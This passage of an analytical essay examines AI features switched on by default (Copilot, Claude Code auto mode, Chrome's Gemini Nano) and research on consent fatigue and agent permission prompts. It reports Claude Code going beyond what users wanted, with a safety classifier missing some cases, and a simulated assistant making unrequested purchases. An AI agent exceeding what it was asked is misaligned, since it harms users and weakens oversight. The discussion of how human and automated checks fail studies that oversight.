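Power BI's new default also applied only where Copilot was "already turned on". In 2024, Microsoft had announced that it would turn Copilot on for organisations that had never changed that setting. An organisation could therefore have the 2025 feature because of the 2024 default, without anyone there having chosen either.

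Viva Glint's own administrators had been able to switch Copilot on or off for a survey programme or a role. Microsoft (2026) announced in January that it would remove those switches, set Copilot to on within Glint and leave a central access panel as the only control. It wanted to end a system in which two separate controls both had to allow Copilot. That is a fair reason, but an organisation that had refused Copilot only in Glint would lose that refusal unless somebody repeated it in the central panel, and the person who had refused might not have access to that panel.

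Microsoft called SharePoint's AI feature "AI in SharePoint" for less than three months before renaming it "Copilot in SharePoint", but the setting that controls it still confusingly refers to a "Knowledge Agent". The setting's default was "NoSites", and Microsoft planned to change it to "AllSites". Microsoft had indicated that it would honour existing opt-outs, but Topedia's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites*, by the systems engineer Tobias Asböck, recommends that anyone who wants the feature off should set "NoSites" again by hand, even though it is already the value shown. Asböck advises administrators not to trust the rollout and to check the setting again in mid-June.

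Microsoft turns on Copilot features in Power Platform, its set of tools for building business apps, once the features are generally available. An administrator who wants them off must contact Microsoft's support staff.

### When an assistant can search everything a user may open

Copilot in SharePoint follows existing permissions, which is an important protection because it gives nobody access to documents they couldn't already open. But those permissions are often broader than anyone intended. A file normally inherits the permissions of its folder or site, and people who share a folder rarely think about what colleagues will save there later.

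Suppose a manager shares a folder with all 5,000 employees to show them the plans for an office move. Later, someone saves a list of proposed redundancies in it. Every employee can open the list, but hardly anyone knows it exists, and perhaps one person comes across it in a year. Then the company gets an assistant that searches everything each user is allowed to open. If 100 people ask whether their department is being reorganised, and the assistant finds the list for half of them, 50 people will have read it. No permissions have changed, but the assistant has removed the difficulty of finding the list, which was all that protected it.

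Administrators can prepare for this by using a SharePoint setting that keeps a site's content out of Copilot and organisation-wide search. But someone first has to work out which sites need it, which could easily take longer than a month in an organisation with years of accumulated folders. If the default changes before then, the organisation will discover which sites needed restricting when their content appears in Copilot's answers to staff.

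The same permissions matter more when the assistant can change files as well as read them. Copilot in SharePoint can organise libraries and create or update documents for users who have editing rights, so an employee with needlessly broad rights could use it to rearrange files that another team depends on.

Microsoft argued that keeping to existing data and permissions in Viva Glint made privacy and security reviews much simpler. That argument is reasonable for a survey tool with a narrow set of data, but much less so for a tool that draws on a company's entire document store.

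Permissions also don't determine where data is processed. As the Power BI default approached, *Standalone Copilot*, a post by sba_ur on Microsoft's forum, described an organisation whose Power BI data was in Canada while its Copilot service was in the United States. The administrator asked whether leaving the feature on would break the rules on where the data had to stay. It made sense to settle this before 7 September, the date in the administrators' portal, because the feature would turn on even if nobody had answered the question.

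### Too many notices to review

Vendors have a decent case for switching features on. In its guide to managing change, Microsoft points out that it releases hundreds of changes a year, that only some affect security or compliance, and that reviewing every one delays the useful ones. It estimates that an IT department that holds changes back could fall up to 60 behind in a month. This appears to describe a department that approves nothing, since 60 a month is 720 a year. Microsoft also considers it impractical to maintain separate versions for specific customers, because all customers share the same cloud service. GitHub argues that users get the latest models without an administrator having to do anything.

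Delay can leave a programmer with a worse model for months because nobody got round to approving a better one. Microsoft's claim that customers who take continuous updates are more satisfied is less persuasive, because the guide gives no figures and organisations that choose frequent updates presumably like them. Microsoft also has an interest in promoting these updates, since it needs people to use new features in order to test and improve them.

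Administrators reply that changes come too fast for them to review. *Microsoft 365 Message Center at Scale* (Jain, 2026) reports that large customers received about 1,400 notices in 2023, 2,000 in 2024 and more than 2,500 in the most recent year. Jain writes for ChangePilot, which sells software for sorting these notices, so the figures warrant some caution. But *How Microsoft Is Modernising M365 Change Management* (Jain, 2026), an account of a webinar with Microsoft staff, gives a similar rise, from 1,500 to 2,000 in a single year.

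At 2,500 notices a year, about ten arrive every working day. If each took ten minutes to read and assess, one person would spend more than ten working weeks a year on them, before testing anything.

Large organisations can spread the work. Jain describes an insurance company with 50,000 users where 20 to 30 people met each week to sort the notices. Attendance declined because most of each meeting concerned products that most attendees didn't manage. An automated system assigned about half of the notices correctly. The analyst who described this later worked at a firm of around 200 people, which rarely opened the Message center, and only when something had broken. The vendor therefore probably has the most control over settings in small organisations, although fewer people are affected in each.

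Better notices might help, though sending more of them would make this worse. In April 2026, Barber (2026) announced in *Modernizing Change Management for Microsoft 365 Customers* that Microsoft would replace its 30-day posts about major changes with a more structured format, beginning with Copilot. An administrator replied underneath that most of the existing notices were AI-generated and had no real content. Barber, who manages the programme at Microsoft, answered that AI helps to draft the notices but that staff read every one.

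The new notices must state whether a feature is on by default, which is a clear improvement. They still arrive late. At the webinar, Microsoft staff promised to send them one week before standard release instead of on launch day, but an administrator can't check years of folder permissions in a week. The notice is short because some features now go from idea to general release in under 60 days, so a month's notice would have to go out when the feature was half built.

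Under the "Deferred release" option, an organisation never receives a faulty feature that Microsoft withdraws during the extra 30 days. But customers can't choose which eligible features to defer. Microsoft also warns that organisation-wide changes may reach everyone at once, whatever release option each user has.

### Microsoft's partial retreat on installing Copilot

In 2026 Microsoft partly backed away from putting Copilot on people's computers, but less than it appeared to. Two apps with similar names were involved.

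The first is the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, which gives users access to Copilot for office work. In September 2025, Microsoft announced that it would automatically install the app on Windows computers outside the European Economic Area that had its desktop office software, unless administrators opted out. On March 16, 2026, Microsoft (2025) amended the notice to say that it had "temporarily disabled" the installations, but gave no reason. Neowin's *Microsoft resumes forced Copilot app installation on some Windows PCs* attributes the pause to a technical issue, which would mean that Microsoft had not changed its mind about installing the app.

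On June 2 Microsoft (2026) announced that installations would resume early that month, and the first stage began on June 4. An administrator who had set the matter aside in March had two days to return to it. On June 15, in the fifth revision of the notice, Microsoft (2025) changed the dates again, to between mid-June and mid-July. Microsoft's Message center shows only the latest version, so anyone who wants to read the earlier ones has to find an outside archive.

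The second app is Microsoft Copilot, the chat assistant built into Windows 11. Microsoft did make this one easier to remove. The Next Web's *Only 3.3 per cent of users pay for Copilot* reports that an April 2026 update let people at home uninstall it like any other app and gave administrators a policy for removing it. The policy works only if both Copilot apps are installed, the user did not install this one personally, and nobody has opened it, even by accident, in the past 28 days.

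Other changes that spring reduced access to Copilot for commercial reasons. From April 15, according to Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*, people without a paid licence could no longer use Copilot chat inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote, though they kept it in Outlook and on the web.

Complaints have had a clearer effect on billing. Microsoft planned to make usage-based charges the default for new Copilot subscriptions that small and medium-sized businesses buy through its resellers. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* that on November 4 the company postponed this for a second time, to between January and March 2027. The resellers, who would have had to explain the bills, had noticed the change before it took effect.

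### What the 3.3% figure measures

The Next Web connects the uninstall option to poor adoption and reports that 3.3% of people with access to Copilot's free chat pay for the full product. The number comes from Microsoft's January 2026 results. In *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, Foley (2026) divides 15 million paid Copilot seats by 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats to get 3.33%.

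A seat is a subscription for one person, and the employer normally buys it. The figure therefore mostly reflects employers' decisions about a product with a list price of $30 a month per person. Employees who want Copilot count as non-buyers if their employer won't pay for it. The figure also leaves out people using the free chat, whose number Microsoft put at "multiples more" than the paid seats, without giving a count.

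The figure is reasonable evidence that switching on a free version does not by itself make organisations buy the paid one, which is roughly what Foley concludes. It is poor evidence about whether people use what the vendor has switched on, since someone could use the free chat every day and not be counted in the 15 million. A paid seat doesn't prove use either, because the 3.3% in the reach formula is only the share of people eligible for the paid features.

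It is also out of date. Open Magazine's *Microsoft Profit Jumps 31% to $35.8 Billion as AI, Cloud Drive Growth* (2026) reports that Copilot had 30 million seats by July 2026. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) gives 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats in October. Copilot's share is therefore about 6.4%, though the two figures are three months apart. Paid uptake has roughly doubled since January, but more than nine in ten seats still lack the paid product.

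Microsoft gave no new Copilot seat count in October, but *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Without a starting number, this growth could mean that Copilot is very popular or that few people used it a year ago. The number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats rose more than eightfold in the year, and at each of them a single purchase made at least 50,000 people eligible to use it.

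## Why repeated consent requests stop working

To let users decide, a vendor can ask for permission each time instead of relying on a default. But people pay less attention to a request after seeing it many times. Psychologists call this weakening response habituation, and its effect on permission requests is called consent fatigue.

People learn to accept prompts that are nearly always safe to accept. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 1,000 times and one of those requests is dangerous. A user who spends ten seconds reading each request needs almost three hours. A user who approves everything unread finishes much sooner, makes the right decision 999 times and may see nothing go wrong for weeks. Approving without reading is therefore a fairly sensible response to the prompts, but it also lets the dangerous request through.

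Older research on browser warnings fits this account. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users continued past about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of warnings about faulty security certificates, which often appear on harmless sites that are badly set up. Firefox users continued past only a third of certificate warnings, so false alarms can't be the whole explanation, and the design of a warning matters too.

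In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept the dialog the more it looked like the licence agreements they were used to clicking through. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues tested cookie banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More visitors accepted tracking when the banner offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. That experiment varied the banner, not how many banners people had already seen, so it is only indirect evidence of habituation.

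### What Claude Code's users approve

More direct evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. For a long time it asked for permission by default before most of these actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%.

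A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because most commands are harmless and even a careful programmer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic notes that users, by contrast, reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently push back on some requests. But many of those rejections may be requests for revisions. According to *permission modes*, Anthropic's guide for users, the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell Claude what to change.

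By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad, with 5% allowing any command and another 43% nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. So the prompts had led many people to give up protection they might have kept if the software had asked less often.

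For another experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

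The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's refusal rate stayed flat. Habituation during a session would produce this decline, but it accounts for only part of the failure, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already formed a habit of approving prompts in other work, or not understood the commands, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

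Human review also added very little to the automated check. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 13.6% may not apply to programmers in general, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also designed the comparison and published it to justify a change to its own product. And the experiment measured only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

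In Anthropic's March tests, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Fifty-two is a small sample, though these cases are more realistic than a planted command.

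Independent evidence on programmers' habits is self-reported and less dramatic. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people judge their own attention poorly.

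### Automatic approval becomes the default

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews potentially risky actions. It blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, and lets the rest run. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

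Auto mode started as an opt-in feature. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for Team customers, and in June 2026 Anthropic extended it to three outside cloud services, again as an opt-in. On August 7, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on August 14 that the new default had taken effect.

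Defaults that an administrator had pinned did not change. People who had set a different mode for themselves also kept it, although Claude Code asked some of them whether they wanted to switch. It asks only once, which is better than the "maybe later" buttons in many apps. Everyone else got auto mode and a notice in the product, including people who were happy with manual approval and so had never saved it in their settings. As with Power BI, the settings did not distinguish people who had deliberately accepted the default from people who had never considered it.

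Enterprise customers, and those who reach Claude through its programming interface or a cloud host, still had to opt in to auto mode. Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month and promised to notify Enterprise administrators first. On October 22 it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them. The change matters to people who have never written code, because in auto mode Claude can send an email without asking.

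Claude Code has since completed the switch to auto mode. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, on every plan and through every provider. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health data still start in manual mode, and so do scripted runs under the latest versions unless someone sets another mode. Administrators can turn auto mode off. The public documentation doesn't make clear whether Enterprise administrators heard about the change beforehand.

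Smaller updates also change which actions need approval. On November 3, Anthropic (2026) added a prompt that appeared before Claude Code sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, it replaced the prompt with an automatic refusal that applied in far fewer cases. The same day, Claude Code stopped asking for approval when mods (add-ons to Claude Code) use tools, even if the user had written a rule requiring a prompt. Rules that forbid an action still applied. Anthropic listed these changes among dozens of others in a public log, so they are silent updates for users who rely on being told directly.

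### Fewer mistakes per action, but more actions

Under auto mode Claude acts with less approval, which makes the new default a capability expansion even though the model is the same. Whether it reduces harm depends on two quantities:

**harmful actions that go ahead = harmful actions attempted × share that nothing stops**

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the automated check missed 11.0%. At those rates, Claude would have to attempt nearly eight times as many harmful actions in auto mode for the same number to go ahead. But for a programmer who reads every prompt and misses only 5%, auto mode would more than double the number that go ahead, even if Claude attempted no more than before. Anthropic conceded in March that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The company still recommends human review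 of high-stakes changes to live systems.

The number of attempts probably does rise. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets Claude work for hours without interruption, and reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more proposed code changes. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions. Many users will welcome this, but such questions sometimes reveal misunderstandings.

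Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the total harm under each mode.

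The change's effect also depends on what users did before. Auto mode sets aside any personal rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, so people with such rules gain protection. People who had set Claude Code to bypass all checks would gain the most, but they kept that setting unless they accepted the offer to switch. Careful reviewers who had never set a mode were switched automatically, and they are the most likely to be worse off.

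### Other ways to ask

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents tended either to interrupt users constantly or to use automated review that users could do little to inspect or control.

One is to let people decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Of the 113 people in the analysis, 34 approved or refused each action individually, 44 decided only on actions that a model had flagged, and 35 began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

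The standing rules did worst, blocking 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% under individual approval and 54% with automated flagging. The main problem was that people put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. The 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered.

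In the group with automated flagging, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved 46% of them. Accurate flagging is much less useful if every doubtful case goes to someone inclined to approve it.

However, people don't always object to actions they didn't request. About nine in ten people who saw the request let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later and did not assign them at random, and the difference between standing rules and automated flagging was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

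Prompts can also explain more about what will happen. Suppose a user tells an assistant to send an accountant only the invoice totals, and the assistant asks to send "report.csv". The request looks fine unless the user knows that the file contains every invoice. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats.

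| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

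Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it around the consequence is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave participants reason to stay alert, and they might read less carefully after 500 harmless ones. At 33 seconds each, 100 detailed prompts would take 55 minutes, so they suit systems that rarely request approval.

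Narrower permissions are one way to ask users for consent less often. Someone who clicks "Always allow" so that an assistant can email one brochure may also have allowed it to email any file to anyone. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets the user limit a permission to certain files and recipients, and asks again only when an action falls outside those limits. On 984 test sequences, the system let 98.3% of harmless actions run without asking and caught 99.4% of those that went too far.

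Sixteen people also tried the system. They granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in an ordinary interface, and 15 of them preferred the new system. The study was very small, and it measured what people chose, not whether they came to less harm. More standing permissions could mean more actions without supervision, although each permission covers much less.

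A system could also predict the user's answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 205 people about sharing data with an agent and found that their preferences were fairly consistent within each context. A model trained on the answers predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That is accurate enough to suggest a setting, but not to decide who can access medical records, because about one prediction in seven was wrong.

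Finally, some actions need no permission beforehand if the user can undo them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the system and interrupted the user less. But this works only for changes that can be delayed. Nobody can take back a leaked password, for example. Users may also start accepting the final review without reading it.

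### What to ask about and what to set once

A simple rule helps to decide when a prompt is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the user would want to refuse the action, L the loss if it goes ahead, r the chance that a user who should refuse actually does, and c the cost of the interruption. The system should ask if:

**p × r × L > c**

Because of habituation, r falls as the number of prompts rises. An unnecessary prompt therefore wastes a few seconds and also makes later prompts less likely to work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires. In its model, a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five. This result comes from a model rather than a study of real reviewers, but the decline in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with it.

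If an assistant asks the user to approve all 60 actions in a session and only the last is dangerous, the user would have roughly a 5% chance of refusing it, judging by Anthropic's figures. A filter could instead select five actions to ask about, with a 90% chance of including the dangerous one. With so few requests, the user would have about a 17% chance of refusing the dangerous action when asked, so the overall chance of a refusal would be 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. That is three times as high but still poor, so the system should block any action that should never happen.

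Prompts are best kept for actions that are rare, hard to undo and too dependent on circumstances for a rule to settle. Examples include paying a new supplier and sending a confidential file to someone for the first time. The prompt should show the consequences of the action, including any conflict with the user's earlier instructions. People seem to have some attention left for such cases. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

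If a user would answer a permission request the same way every time, it is better to set the answer once. Nearly all of those respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, so an assistant shouldn't need to ask before it opens each file in a project folder. Of the same respondents, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. They should be able to say so once instead of having to notice and refuse every request. An assistant can make reversible changes without asking and let the user review them together afterward.

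However, the options must be narrow enough for people to commit to. In Yan's experiment, a single rule covered all spending, so "never" would have blocked a taxi the user had requested and "allow" would have let through the lounge pass. Unsurprisingly, most people chose "ask". They might have found it easier to decide on a spending limit or a list of approved recipients in advance.

Users should also be asked clearly whether an assistant may act without asking at all, because the question comes up once and the answer affects every later action. Anthropic asked some of the users who had already set a mode and sent the rest a notice.

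Operators that rely on human approval can measure whether it works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and rotating reviewers between tasks before they tire. It also recommends choosing reviewers who do not benefit when the work is approved. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the operator should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and restrict what the agent can do.

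## How automatic software updates add AI features to devices

Software makers once asked users to consent to updates. In 2009, Firefox asked its users to accept each new version before installing it. Opera sent its users to its website to reinstall the browser, which typically took about ten decisions. Many people never installed the updates, and browser makers have since moved towards updates that install themselves. Automatic updates dealt with a serious security problem, but they also gave vendors a way to put AI features on people's devices without asking.

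### Why silent updates are good for security

A security fix protects only the people who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, so people who delay updating may be in more danger after the patch comes out than before.

*Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) measured how long people delayed installing browser updates. Most browsers report their full version number to every website they visit, so the study could count the people running each version every day from Google's web server logs. It followed recent releases of four browsers for 21 days. These are the best results for each browser.

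| Browser | How an update got installed | Share of daily users on the newest version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Automatically, with no prompt | 97% |
| Firefox | Automatic download, then one click | 85% |
| Safari | Through Apple's system updater, usually by hand | 53% |
| Opera | By hand, as a fresh installation | 24% |

Three weeks after a browser flaw was fixed, 3% of Chrome users and 76% of Opera users would still have a version with the flaw.

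This wasn't an experiment. People who chose Opera may have differed from people who chose Chrome, and Duebendorfer worked for Google, whose method came out best. But the gap is so large that differences between users are unlikely to explain all of it. Safari's share also fell to 33% when Apple began to require a recent version of its operating system, which suggests that obstacles do matter. (Chrome wasn't the fastest at first. Firefox led for the first five days, probably because its prompt got people to restart the browser, while Chrome installed the update and waited.)

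Organisations still patch slowly. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they took about 55 days to fix half of the software flaws that the US government lists as under attack, while the median time until mass exploitation appeared online was five days.

The browser study is better evidence for silent patches than for silent features, because Duebendorfer and Frei counted only minor updates and left out major upgrades, which change the interface more. People who wrote to them about avoiding updates complained of interruptions, breakages and new interfaces they liked less than the old ones. If people refuse patches partly because of the features that come with them, bundling the two makes security worse wherever users can still decline updates. Duebendorfer and Frei still recommended silent updates, but conceded that these shift control from the user to the vendor.

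### How a feature gets into an installed browser

Chrome is a good example of automatic updating because Google documents most of the process. The most familiar part is the background updater, a separate program that downloads and installs new versions of the browser, which take effect when the user restarts Chrome. An organisation can pin Chrome to one version, but Google's *Updates technical document* (2021) advises against doing so for long because an old version may lack critical fixes.

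A second updater runs inside the browser. According to Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, this component updater replaces individual parts of the browser without updating the whole, and starts checking for new versions six minutes after registering the parts at start-up. One such part is the list of revoked certificates, which are website security credentials the browser should no longer trust. According to Google's 2021 guide for administrators, components usually changed outside the normal release cycle only when a major issue came up. Google now also uses component updates to deliver AI models.

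Companies can also use feature flags to turn features on or off without sending out a new version of the software. Chrome downloads a configuration file with the flag settings when it starts and every 30 minutes afterwards, according to Google's *Understand Chrome Variations*. For staged rollouts, Chrome combines the file with a random number stored locally to assign each browser to a group. If a feature comes under attack, Google can turn it off with a flag much faster than it could send a new version to billions of people.

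A device also has to pass an eligibility check before it receives an AI model. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes a short graphics test that estimates the device's speed. Depending on the result, Chrome downloads a larger or smaller version of Gemini Nano, Google's model for personal devices, or no model at all. The same version of Chrome may therefore have a more capable model on a faster laptop.

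Chrome updates the model just as quietly, downloading a complete new model in the background and swapping it in. The next request from a website goes to the new one. In *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, Ellis (2025) asked on a Google forum whether developers could choose which version of the model to use. A Google engineer replied that users won't know when an update has happened and that nobody can stay on an older model. An internal page in Chrome shows the current version, but a website's code can't read it. A website that depends on the model may therefore start behaving differently on some visitors' computers, even though its programmers have changed nothing.

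### A 4 GB model arrives in Chrome

In April 2026, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff found Chrome installing Gemini Nano. He published his evidence in early May in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, on his blog That Privacy Guy.

Hanff created a new Chrome profile on April 23 for an automated privacy audit of 100 websites. A program kept each site open for five minutes, and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. On April 29, he found 4 GB of model files in the profile during a routine clean-up.

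The Mac's operating system keeps a log of the files that programs create, change and delete, which Chrome can't edit. Hanff used it to reconstruct what had happened on April 24:

- At 16:38:54, Chrome created a folder for the model.
- At 16:47:22, it began unpacking three downloads at the same time: the model, a certificate-revocation update and a refresh of the browser's preload data.
- At 16:53:22, it moved the model to its final location and registered four smaller models that work alongside it.

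The installation took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Chrome's own records match the log. They include the same model version, an assessment of the computer's hardware and an active feature flag for downloading the model in the background. On April 20, three days before the profile existed, Google's updater had fetched a 7 MB control file that specified where Chrome should get the model.

Chrome installed a large AI model in a profile that no person had ever used, within the same few minutes as a security update.

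Hanff also cited several reports from Windows users that Chrome had downloaded the model again after they deleted it. A user had described the same problem on Google's forum months earlier, in *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* (vvanglro hulk, 2025). The user had turned off every setting that seemed relevant and deleted the folder, but the folder came back. A Google engineer answered that there was no way to stop websites from triggering the download, and that Chrome might download the model just for scam detection.

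Journalists who checked Hanff's claims got mixed results. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that its writer found the file on one Mac, deleted it and saw it return several minutes later. The file was missing from a second Mac and a colleague's laptop, but appeared on the writer's personal laptop shortly after a Chrome update. *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome*, from the German technology site heise online, reports that the file was on none of the systems the site tested. Eligibility checks and a staged rollout would produce such differences, so heise's result doesn't refute Hanff's, but it does show that Chrome had not put the model on every computer.

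### Google's reply and the off switch

Google told Engadget that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024. The company said the model supports scam detection and tools for web developers without sending users' data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it when the device runs low on resources. In February 2026, Google began rolling out a setting that turns the model off, deletes it and prevents further downloads.

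Processing text on the device has a privacy advantage over sending it to a server. Chrome had been doing this for two years, but that doesn't show that users knew. Android Authority reported that the off switch wasn't available to all users. 9to5Google (2026) found it on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook running the same version of Chrome, and heise online couldn't see it on its test systems.

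Administrators had been able to block the model for much longer. STIG Viewer's *GenAI local foundational model must be disabled* (2025) reproduces a rule, from a US defence security guide of May 2025, requiring administrators to do so. According to the rule, Chrome downloads the model automatically if they set no policy. The download and how to prevent it were therefore documented about a year before Hanff's post, but in a place where home users had no reason to look.

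Google has since explained more fully when Chrome downloads the model. Kerns (2026) reports in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* that, by August 2026, Google's help page listed about 20 GB of free disk space and an unmetered connection as requirements for the download. The model itself still takes up about 4 GB. The connection requirement partly answers Hanff's concern about people with capped data plans. Google also warned on the page that Chrome may download the files again after users delete them, which users can prevent with the "On-device AI" setting.

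Chrome also makes the model available to websites, which may matter more than the disk space it takes up. The security company TrendAI warns in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* that once the model is installed, any website with an ordinary secure connection can run it, with no consent prompt, no sign that it is in use and no limit on how often. Someone who has never opened an AI feature may therefore have a model on their computer that websites can run.

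### What the logs leave open

Hanff's records are good evidence of what was downloaded and when, but weaker evidence of what triggered the download. He says Chrome started it on its own, but a website can also trigger it by calling one of the browser's AI functions. According to Google, a site that only checks whether the model is available can sometimes trigger it too, if the profile is new and scam detection is active. Hanff's profile was new and was being used to visit 100 websites. The background-download flag supports his explanation but doesn't rule out a website as the trigger. Under either explanation, the model was downloaded without a person asking for it.

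Hanff also concluded that Google deliberately starts the download before users have anywhere to refuse it, calling this "design, not oversight". His evidence was that the same rollout flag started the download and controlled whether the settings for on-device AI appeared. But if one flag controls both, they should become available together, which is an ordinary way to release a feature with its settings. Engadget pointed out that Hanff had overlooked the off switch, although his own list of flags includes the one that reveals it. The stronger complaint is that a switch is of little use to people who don't know about either the switch or the download.

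He accuses Google of hiding the model in a folder with an obscure name, "OptGuideOnDeviceModel". The name is unhelpful, but programmers often name folders for their own convenience, and the logs can't show whether Google had another motive.

His criticism of Chrome's "AI Mode" button is more persuasive. The button in the address bar sends queries to Google's servers, while the local model supports less visible features such as help with writing. A person who finds a 4 GB model on their computer could reasonably assume that AI Mode uses it and keeps their queries private. Google therefore has a good reason to label the button better, whether or not it foresaw the confusion.

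The environmental estimate that received much of the press attention depends on a guess about how many devices received the model, a number Google doesn't publish. Hanff calculated that delivering the model once to between 100 million and a billion devices would cause emissions of 6,000 to 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is 0.06 kg per device, and heise online compares the download to streaming a film. Hanff also argues that the download broke European privacy law.

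### Claude Desktop's browser files

Two weeks before his post about Chrome, Hanff had accused Anthropic of similar behaviour. By his account, the company's Claude Desktop app wrote a small configuration file into seven Chromium-based browsers. The file lets a browser extension exchange messages with a program on the computer, here to allow Claude to operate the browser. Hanff reported that the app did not ask permission, offered no way to opt out and restored the files at each launch if the user had removed them.

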